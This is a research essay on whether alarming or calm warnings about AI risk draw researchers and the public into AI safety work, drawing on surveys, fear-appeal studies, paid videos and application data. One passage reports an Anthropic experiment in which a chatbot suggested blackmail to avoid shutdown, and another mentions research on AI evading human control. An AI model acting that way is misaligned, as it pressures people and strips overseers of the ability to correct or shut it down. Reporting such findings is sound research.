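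Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded Apollo Research, reached a similar view. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) describes between 100 and 200 conversations, most of them with doctoral students. People took him less seriously when he began with existential risk, and found the subject more interesting when he began with a technical problem such as interpretability. He also had more success with papers than with blog posts. He advised offering each researcher a project close to their own, such as reward design for someone working on reinforcement learning. This fits Baum's theory that advocates should appeal to researchers' own motives.

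Even so, people who agreed that the problem was serious rarely changed what they did. Many preferred to describe their existing topic as AI safety, the relabelling that Bostrom saw little use in. Hobbhahn came to think that explaining the problem was still worthwhile, because academics who never work on safety will review its papers, teach students and decide who gets funding.

Hobbhahn still discussed extinction in many of his conversations, usually after about half an hour, and he distinguished between saying that experts are highly uncertain about the risk and saying "We're all gonna die". His evidence therefore supports changing the order and tone of the argument more than its content. The evidence is also only his impression of his own conversations, and he notes that his pitch improved over time.

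The evidence about senior scientists, whom the field most needs, is mixed. Hobbhahn found postdocs and professors the most dismissive, although he had spoken to only a handful of professors. In Gates's interviews, researchers who accepted both arguments tended to have more highly cited work and to come from higher-ranked universities. That result comes from searching through many possible correlations, some of which would appear by chance.

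### "Other people are on top of this"

Many of Gates's interviewees assumed that AI companies, governments or society had the problem under control or would deal with it in time. These interviews took place in early 2022, when the world had about 300 technical safety researchers by McAleese's estimate. The interviewees made much the same assumption as the British parliamentarian who trusted a company's board to stop a dangerous project, though they knew far more about AI.

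This supports the worry about complacency, but it doesn't show that calm messages cause it, since many interviewees had heard little about AI safety at all. Gates's report suggests telling researchers how small and poorly funded the safety community is compared with the companies building AI. Recruiters can do that calmly, and it gives researchers a better reason to help than a more frightening description of the danger would.

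### Experiments since ChatGPT

A later survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), compared different kinds of warning more directly. Field surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience and randomly gave each of them one of four short readings. One was Russell's essay from the Gates and Burns pilot. Another was a vivid, emotional account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The third was a well-known warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk.

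Concern about AI rose slightly after the readings, but neither the rise nor the differences between readings were statistically significant. Respondents found Russell's essay the most convincing. One complained that a reading contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to extrapolating from a graph. A calmer tone would have addressed the complaint about drama, but not the objections about evidence and extrapolation.

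The experiment was too small to show that tone doesn't matter. Only 87 people continued past the readings, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of half a point on the five-point scale. The readings took less than five minutes, and Field didn't check whether any change lasted.

Field's other results suggest that many researchers are neither convinced nor dismissive. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Most (63%) knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation.

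People who knew such terms were less likely to think the risks were overstated, and Field suggests that scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. But the link was weak, with familiarity with instrumental convergence accounting for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried are more likely to read about alignment. About 10 respondents were safety researchers, who knew the terms and were worried, and they may account for part of the link.

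A much starker message had less effect on people who already knew the arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of an audience at Harvard before and after Soares argued that advanced AI threatens extinction and answered objections. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the 32 who had already heard or read a great deal, seven raised it and one lowered it. Of the 10 who described their knowledge as expert, none raised it and two lowered it.

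This suggests that an argument's success with a general audience is a poor guide to whether it will persuade a specialist. It doesn't show that alarm puts experts off. Those 10 people called themselves experts in the arguments, and they weren't necessarily AI researchers. People who have already heard an argument also have less reason to change their minds when they hear it again.

### How researchers' views have changed since 2022

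The biggest change is in how soon researchers expect very capable AI. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. This matters for recruitment because none of Gates's interviewees who thought human-level AI would never arrive was interested in alignment research, while 22% of those who thought it would arrive were interested or already working on it. Progress in AI has probably enlarged the pool of possible recruits more than any change in the field's messages has.

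In a 2023 survey, AI researchers put the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to Kestin and Soares. These figures need some caution. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who ignored her invitation to the survey, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that people keen to have their voices heard were more likely to reply. Another computer scientist, Thomas Dietterich, doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully.

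Most researchers were still not pessimistic overall. In a University College London poll of more than 4,200 AI researchers in summer 2024, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater (Tech Brew, 2025). A researcher can consistently believe that AI's benefits outweigh its risks and also see a 5% chance of disaster, just as a patient can favour an operation that carries a risk of death.

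AI researchers seemed more worried by late 2026. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The London poll used a different question, so the two results don't measure a trend. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives better evidence of change because it tracks a standing panel. Its experts raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months before spring 2026, but they include economists and policy researchers, and a large impact could be a good one.

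The people giving the warnings have changed too. In 2022 some researchers wanted to hear from AI researchers instead of philosophers. The next year Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected scientists in the field, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano, whose talk in the pilot surveyed research directions, now speaks of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly and very soon. Researchers who dismissed such warnings from philosophers may listen to Hinton.

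Discussing extreme scenarios still seems riskier for researchers in universities than for those in companies. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Staff at frontier labs said they discussed it regularly and that their leaders encouraged them to. Academics described a culture of scepticism, and one said that anybody who raised such ideas risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

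The count of 20 can't represent AI researchers in general. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those came through personal contacts and recommendations. The difference in culture between labs and universities is more useful to a recruiter. A lab engineer who finds a warning about self-improving AI persuasive can discuss it over lunch, while a young academic who agrees just as strongly may keep quiet until after getting tenure. A respectable technical project lets the academic act on the concern without defending the whole argument to colleagues.

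### What happened to cryonics and nanotechnology

Advocates can also offend an entire profession. In 2017 Luke Muehlhauser studied how several young fields had grown, choosing some because they resembled research on AI risk as it stood in 2016. His report for Open Philanthropy, *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, includes two fields that grew very slowly: cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and molecular nanotechnology, a proposal for tiny machines that would build things atom by atom.

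Advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology sought publicity before they had done much technical work, and they dismissed the scientists in the closest fields. Those scientists resented seeing unproven ideas get more attention than their own research, and some wrongly suspected that the attention had also brought in a lot of money. According to a history by a supporter of cryonics, cryobiologists called cryonics practitioners frauds until the practitioners threatened to sue, changed the rules of professional societies to keep them out, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Eric Drexler, who created molecular nanotechnology, was largely left out of the American government's nanotechnology programme in 2003.

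The simplest explanation for both fields' slow growth is that they promised things scientists had good reason to think impossible. Muehlhauser says this may explain all of it, and he is very unsure that hostility made any difference. Publicity didn't ruin every young field. Friedrich Hayek's free-market movement flourished after *Reader's Digest* brought his book *The Road to Serfdom* to a mass audience in 1945, though the movement also spent decades cultivating academics and had the support of big business. Having little technical work to show, or insulting the people who might have done it, may harm a field more than seeking attention does.

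*New Report on Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) lists the ordinary methods that worked in other fields: workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres. Bioethics grew on perhaps $10 million to $20 million of philanthropic money from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and one of its institutes had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. In law and economics, which applies economic analysis to legal questions, about 40% of American federal judges had attended a seminar for judges by 1990. A programme that paid economics students to take law degrees placed 16 of its 33 fellows in academic jobs.

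Bioethics also shows that a field can succeed without the approval of the established profession. Many doctors were annoyed when theologians and philosophers became the authorities on medical ethics. But doctors had neglected the subject, and bioethicists were ready when courts and government commissions needed experts. Demand for AI auditors could give safety researchers a similar opportunity.

### How well the comparison fits AI safety now

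In 2016, AI safety looked more like cryonics than it does today. The field had a bestselling book but few technical results, and it now has thousands of conference papers. Its central claim has also become easier to believe, because anyone can use an AI system that does things most researchers thought were decades away. Cryonics has had no similar advance, since nobody has revived a frozen person.

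The largest difference from cryonics is that frontier labs hire safety researchers. Cryobiologists could shut out cryonics because they controlled the jobs, the societies and, potentially, the equipment. Computer science professors have no such power over AI safety. A graduate whose department considers her interest in extinction risk eccentric may still get a job at Anthropic, with a much higher salary and better computers. Academic hostility is therefore unlikely to stop the field from growing.

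How professors react to alarming messages could affect which parts of the field grow. Professors decide who gets university posts, and they train the students other employers want to hire. If alarming messages put professors off while the labs keep recruiting, more safety researchers will end up at companies instead of universities, the loss that worries Frazier and Chandar.

The labs can also shut out their critics, which the cryobiologists only threatened to do. An outside evaluator can't test an unreleased model unless the company provides it, so an evaluator that insults the company could lose access to the models it studies. A law guaranteeing access would protect outspoken evaluators better than changing their tone would.

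## How public warnings affect the public, and whether concern turns into applicants

Public warnings about AI make people more worried, at least for a short time. In experiments, headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's power to cause a catastrophe, and did not consistently lower their concern about present harms. Whether this worry brings anyone into AI safety work is much less clear. Research on frightening health messages suggests that a warning works better if it also explains what would reduce the danger, but a career is a far bigger commitment than a vaccination, so the finding may not carry over. Applications to safety programmes have grown quickly, but AI has improved quickly over the same years and would have attracted people even without the warnings.

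### Whether extinction headlines distract from present harms

Critics such as Bender say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments from February to June 2024 (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). The first experiment used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

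Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style. The table compares people who read the existential-risk headlines with the control group.

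| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
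| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a change this large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and a few would probably look significant by luck.

Only one result suggests that warnings about existential risk distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not replicate this result. Based on a calculation from its published figures, a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. Participants also thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines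 they had read.

This is good evidence that people can worry about both. Hoes says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that the long-term discussion "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". But survey participants can worry about both without giving anything up, whereas a foundation can't spend the same million dollars on both extinction risk and bias. A recent review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), points out that the experiments don't rule out this kind of distraction or effects on regulators' attention.

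The experiments compared headlines on different topics, all in the same newspaper style, so they can't show whether a calm warning about extinction works better than an alarmist one. The first two experiments included questions about a petition for responsible AI development, but none of the experiments had any about careers. A rise of a quarter of a point on a five-point scale is also small, and it doesn't show that anyone would decide to retrain.

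### The case for talking about jobs and children instead

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction warnings have failed to mobilise the public and that campaigners should talk about AI's effects on jobs and children instead. Two of the four writers work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. People who run campaigns have an interest in finding that the choice of message matters. But the writers had no obvious reason to want extinction warnings to do badly, since they say early warnings moved them to act.

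They give three psychological reasons for the failure. The first is that reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message and hold on to their existing beliefs. This idea comes from terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s.

People also underestimate exponential growth. If an AI ability doubled every four months, it would be 512 times as great after three years. Someone who saw the first doubling and expected the same absolute gain every four months would predict only a tenfold increase. Forecasts based on exponential growth can therefore feel absurd even if the arithmetic is right.

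The third reason is that people engage more with information they can connect to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, but most parents can imagine a child becoming dangerously attached to a chatbot. The 1983 film *The Day After* seems to be a counterexample, because it affected public opinion about nuclear war even though no nuclear war had happened on the scale it showed. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that its audience knew about Hiroshima and that many people still remembered bombed cities.

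All of this is inferred from other subjects, and the paper states that it has no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect messages about AI. Its search data are also weak. Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023 but stayed very low, while searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until news of suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025. Someone who took the extinction statement seriously might have searched for something else, or written to a politician without searching at all.

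The paper's own message test is better evidence. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four messages drawn at random from a set of 18, with three on each of six themes, and chose which would make people most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs ranked first on average, and those about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. People more often chose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive, with existential risk ranking last.

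Respondents had to choose between messages, so they couldn't give everything a high score. But the scores show only how strong each message was compared with the others, so the message in last place might still persuade many people. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single weak one could distort the results. One odd sentence about an AI therapist lowered the mental health average, and one badly written sentence about extinction could have done the same for its theme. The test also didn't require anyone to sign or write anything.

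The level of concern doesn't explain the ranking. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people were worried about losing control of AI, and in their own five-country survey 57% were worried about jobs. The questions were worded differently, but extinction warnings may not lead to action even among people who already share the worry.

The national average may be a poor guide to recruitment. A politician needs millions of voters to care about AI, but the AI safety field would struggle to absorb a few thousand applicants. Existential risk ranked last of six themes nationally but fourth among people aged 18 to 24, a group that includes most students. The writers suggest that members of the AI safety community are unusual in being able to hear about mortal danger and respond effectively. If so, a message could bore or repel 99% of the public and still be the best way to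 find recruits.

A campaign about jobs might also interest technical people. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a group they call Tech-Positive Urbanites, about 20 million people across the five countries. Its members are highly educated, use AI heavily, often have technical jobs and worry about losing them. An engineer from this group might be the kind of experienced recruit employers want. But she might come to work on employment policy, and the field would then have to interest her in its other problems.

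The writers expect a similar shift in politics. Public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to compulsory testing and outside audits, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They concede that the political response could instead stop at parental controls.

### What research on frightening messages has found

Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested "fear appeals", messages that try to change behaviour by stressing a danger. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling about 27,000 people. On average, people who saw the more frightening message moved further towards what it recommended than people who saw a milder message or none. The difference was 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person in the frightened group scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

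The effect was about twice as large when the message also said that people could do what it recommended or that doing so would help (0.43, against 0.21 without). It was also about twice as large for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, as for repeated ones, such as exercising (again 0.43 against 0.21). Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average.

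In the 21 comparisons that allowed a test, highly frightening messages were no more persuasive than moderately frightening ones. The estimated difference was −0.05, with a margin of error of about 0.3. This gives little support to advocates who expect a more frightening message to succeed where a moderate one failed, or to critics who expect it to drive people away.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, distinguished reassurance that an action works (response efficacy) from reassurance that people can do it (self-efficacy). Across 158 comparisons, fear appeals were more effective when they explained that the recommended action worked, but explaining that people could do it made no clear difference. However, researchers have rarely tested the two separately, and only one suitable experiment had varied each independently.

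Some psychologists remain sceptical of fear appeals. An earlier review, *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, found that people were most defensive when a message combined strong fear with little reassurance that they could do anything. A warning that everyone will die and nobody can stop it fits that description. Peters and colleagues, whose work Bigsby and Albarracín discuss, pooled eight comparisons of people's behaviour and found an effect of only 0.11, which was not statistically significant.

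Many experiments measure attitudes or intentions because behaviour is harder to track. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally had favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one study checked whether people got vaccinated, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference. Gates's follow-up of AI researchers also found a gap between interest and action.

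These reviews also bear on the claim that mentioning death puts people off. Of Tannenbaum and colleagues' 248 samples, 89 saw messages that used the word "death", and the predictions the reviewers tested from terror management theory failed. But when a message asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, the effect was −0.11 if it mentioned death and 0.48 if it didn't. The reviewers treated these results as equal because their margins of error overlapped, but with only 18 samples in one group and six in the other, they could easily have missed a real difference. An AI researcher's self-esteem often depends heavily on her work. If the difference is real, "your work may kill everyone" would be an especially bad way to address her, as Baum's account of defensiveness also suggests.

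### How far this applies to choosing a career

About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín reviewed were about health. Getting vaccinated takes an hour and protects the person who does it, while a career in AI safety may last decades and will reduce the researcher's own chance of dying in a catastrophe by only a tiny amount.

Messages about the environment are a closer comparison, because there too a person's own efforts do little to make that person safer. Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of only 0.06 for environmental messages, against 0.55 for messages about cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues had found 0.24 for environmental and social topics, but they counted changes in attitude as well as in intentions and behaviour. Both estimates come from about a dozen comparisons. They suggest that a frightening message about a shared danger may change people's attitudes more than their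 intentions or behaviour.

A small average effect can still matter to a field that needs only a few people. Suppose that willingness to change careers for AI safety follows a bell curve, and only people more than three standard deviations above the average, about one in 740, would do it. A message that shifted everybody up by 0.29 standard deviations would raise that to about one in 300, or two and a half times as many. A shift of 0.06 would add about a fifth. Real messages don't shift everybody equally, so this shows only that a message could have a small effect on the average person and still have a large effect on recruitment.

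The findings suggest that recruiters should ask people to take a single action, such as applying for a course by Friday, rather than to devote their careers to the field. Fear appeals are best at promoting single actions, and a career takes years of repeated effort. A good course can supply the later motivation that frightening headlines can't, through colleagues and interesting work.

Response efficacy is harder to provide honestly. A health campaign can say that a vaccine prevents tetanus because doctors have checked. Nobody knows whether today's alignment research will prevent a catastrophe, so a recruiter who promised that it would might get more applicants but would be misleading them. Recruiters can truthfully describe smaller successes, such as a test that exposed a dangerous fault in a model. MIRI's message makes recruiting researchers especially difficult because it combines a warning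 of very severe danger with the view that research won't succeed in time. It gives a clearer purpose to people who might campaign for a halt.

The people in these experiments also differ from likely applicants. The samples in Bigsby and Albarracín's review were on average 74% female, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked slightly better with women. By their estimate, the effect would be about 0.14 smaller on a 30% female audience than on a 74% female one, a difference of nearly half the average effect. Technical AI audiences are mostly male, so the effect on them may be weaker.

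### From private persuasion to paid videos

For about a decade, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. That work created a supply of people for AI labs, universities, think tanks and the American government. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that some groups had turned to the general public and were paying online creators to make videos about AI.

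ControlAI has reached far more people by paying for videos by other creators than through its own YouTube channel. The videos on its channel in 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 views in total. One video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 video projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supports experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they publish in that time is about AI's effects on society.

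The videos vary widely in tone. One ControlAI collaboration was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", but other sponsored videos explain how quickly AI is improving or describe models behaving unexpectedly. Hank Green, who hosted the SciShow episode, says he takes the warnings seriously but leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". A viewer who trusts him may get a much calmer message than ControlAI would have written.

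Alarm attracts clicks. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video did badly at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", which he based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The video was otherwise the same, so the new title probably explains much of the increase, though YouTube may also have begun recommending it for some other reason. The view count doesn't measure whether people believed the video or did anything after watching it.

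A video with a large audience can produce very few recruits. Suppose 1% of the 1.8 million people who watched the SciShow episode followed a link to learn more, and 1% of those took a course, making 180 students. If one in twenty later worked in the field, roughly the rate estimated earlier for BlueDot, the video would have produced nine workers, some of whom would have joined anyway. That could easily justify the cost of the video if all nine became good researchers, but beginners would add less value while there are too few people to supervise them.

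Videos may be more useful for recruiting communicators and campaigners. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who founded the research group Palisade, told the newspaper that there was now plenty of research on AI evading human control and that the field needed people to explain it. Creators also reach people outside the Berkeley network. Janet Oganah, one of the Frame fellows, mostly discusses AI's effects on work, and her audience is about 70% women, with many viewers from the African diaspora. Because the field hires through personal connections, it would benefit from recruiting some of those viewers, if employers were willing to consider them.

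### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The clearest alleged case of dangerous panic came in April 2026, when somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive. Fortune (2026) reported no injuries. Federal prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man from Texas and said he was carrying a document that opposed AI and discussed "our impending extinction".

He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. At a hearing in July, prosecutors said he also had a list of AI executives' names and addresses and had threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. His lawyer said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The hearing did not settle either side's claims.

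Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was among the industry figures who blamed the attack on incendiary talk by "doomers". A Substack account in the suspect's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which gives the accusation some support. Lehane also has a reason to make the accusation, since the people he blames want to restrict his company. If the allegations are true, illness may explain why the man turned violent, and warnings about extinction may have influenced his choice of target.

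Neither a single case nor the experiments described above can show how often warnings lead to violence. If one person in a million reacted dangerously to a warning, a study of 10,800 people would have about a 1% chance of including one. A video with 10 million views could reach several such people. Advocates therefore have good reason to condemn violence explicitly and to give frightened people something lawful and useful to do, even if they are sure their warnings are accurate.

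### What application numbers can and can't show

Applications to MATS grew about twentyfold in three years, or about 2.7-fold a year, according to Transformer. Those years included the pause letter, the extinction statement and Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but the timing alone doesn't show that these warnings caused the growth.

AI's own progress is the most obvious alternative explanation, because it can prompt both warnings and applications. Suppose a powerful new model comes out in March, scientists publish an alarmed letter in April, and a student who has been using the model applies for a fellowship in May. A chart would show applications rising after the letter even if the student had never heard of it. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about a week before the pause letter, so it would be hard to separate their effects even with weekly figures.

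Several other things could raise the count:

- Fellowships became better known as their graduates found jobs and told their friends.
- Donors paid for more places and for stipends, which make an application more worthwhile.
- One person can apply to five programmes, and language models make each application quicker to write.
- Safety experience became more valuable to frontier labs, which pay very well.

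Comparing safety programmes with ordinary machine-learning degrees would help separate the effect of a warning about extinction from the effect of progress in AI. Progress should attract more applicants to both, but the warning is less likely to increase applications for the degrees. If safety applications rose 60% after a warning and applications for the degrees rose 40%, safety programmes would have gained only about 14% relative to the degrees (1.6 ÷ 1.4). Even that 14% could come from larger stipends. The warning might also put some people off machine-learning degrees, in which case the comparison would overstate its effect on safety applications.

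Asking members of the field how they entered it has a different weakness, because it misses everyone whom the warnings left unmoved or put off. Finding that 90% of safety researchers had read *Superintelligence*, for example, would be little evidence that the book drew them into the field if 90% of similar students who chose other careers had read it too. Trippenbach and colleagues write that everyone in the AI safety community was "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", but they cite no survey, and even unanimous agreement among members would not show how the warnings affected people outside the field.

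People also don't reliably remember what caused their decisions. A person might read an alarming book at 19, forget about it, meet a friend at 23 who works at METR, and then take a course. If asked what brought her into the field, she could reasonably name any of the three. Survey designers would learn more by asking for the whole sequence, with dates, and by putting the same questions to people who started an application and never finished it.

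### An experiment that could settle the question

Advocates could answer much of this question by randomly choosing which warning people see. The simplest experiment would use online advertisements aimed at computer science students and working engineers. All the warnings would make the same claims about severity, certainty and timing, so the experiment wouldn't require misleading anyone. Half would use frightening language and half would be calm. Within each half, some would end by explaining what safety researchers do and why their work might help, and the others would just give a link. A fifth group of people would see an unrelated advertisement.

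| Group | Language | Explains what would help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frightening | Yes |
| 2 | Frightening | No |
| 3 | Calm | Yes |
| 4 | Calm | No |
| 5 | Unrelated advertisement | No |

A randomized experiment would separate the effect of fear from the effect of explaining what people can do, which campaigns usually change together. Because people would be randomly assigned to see different versions of the message, a new AI model or a larger stipend would affect all the groups equally.

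The experiment would have to be large, since few people apply. If 1 in 1,000 people in the control group applied for a safety programme and a warning raised that to 1.5 in 1,000, researchers would need about 78,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Five groups would need about 390,000 people, far more than in any survey described here but less than a quarter of the audience for one of ControlAI's paid videos.

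A frightening advertisement might bring in twice as many applicants but no more people whom an employer would hire, so counting applications would not be enough. The programmes' selectors should score applicants without knowing which advertisement they had seen, and researchers should check two years later who was working in the field. This would require applicants' consent and a way to link the advertisements to applications, so the results would probably be best for people who had clicked on one.

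Professors and senior engineers need a separate test, because the field is shortest of experienced people and advertisements for beginners would barely reach them. Researchers could send each of several thousand professors and senior engineers one of the same messages, chosen at random, then invite them all to supervise a paid student project. The share who accepted would be a much better measure than the share who said they liked the message. If the frightening version produced more student applicants but fewer supervisors, field-builders would know roughly how many supervisors the field was losing for each extra student applicant.

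Even this experiment couldn't reproduce the effect of a bestselling book or a statement that leads the news for a week. Such events affect people partly because everyone discusses them, which leaves no comparison group of people who haven't heard. Researchers could instead compare countries where a book's translation came out at different times, and see whether applications rose first where the book appeared first. The results would be less reliable than an experiment's, because publishers don't choose dates at random and many applicants read English. They would still be better evidence than a count of applications before and after a warning in a year when AI itself was changing quickly.
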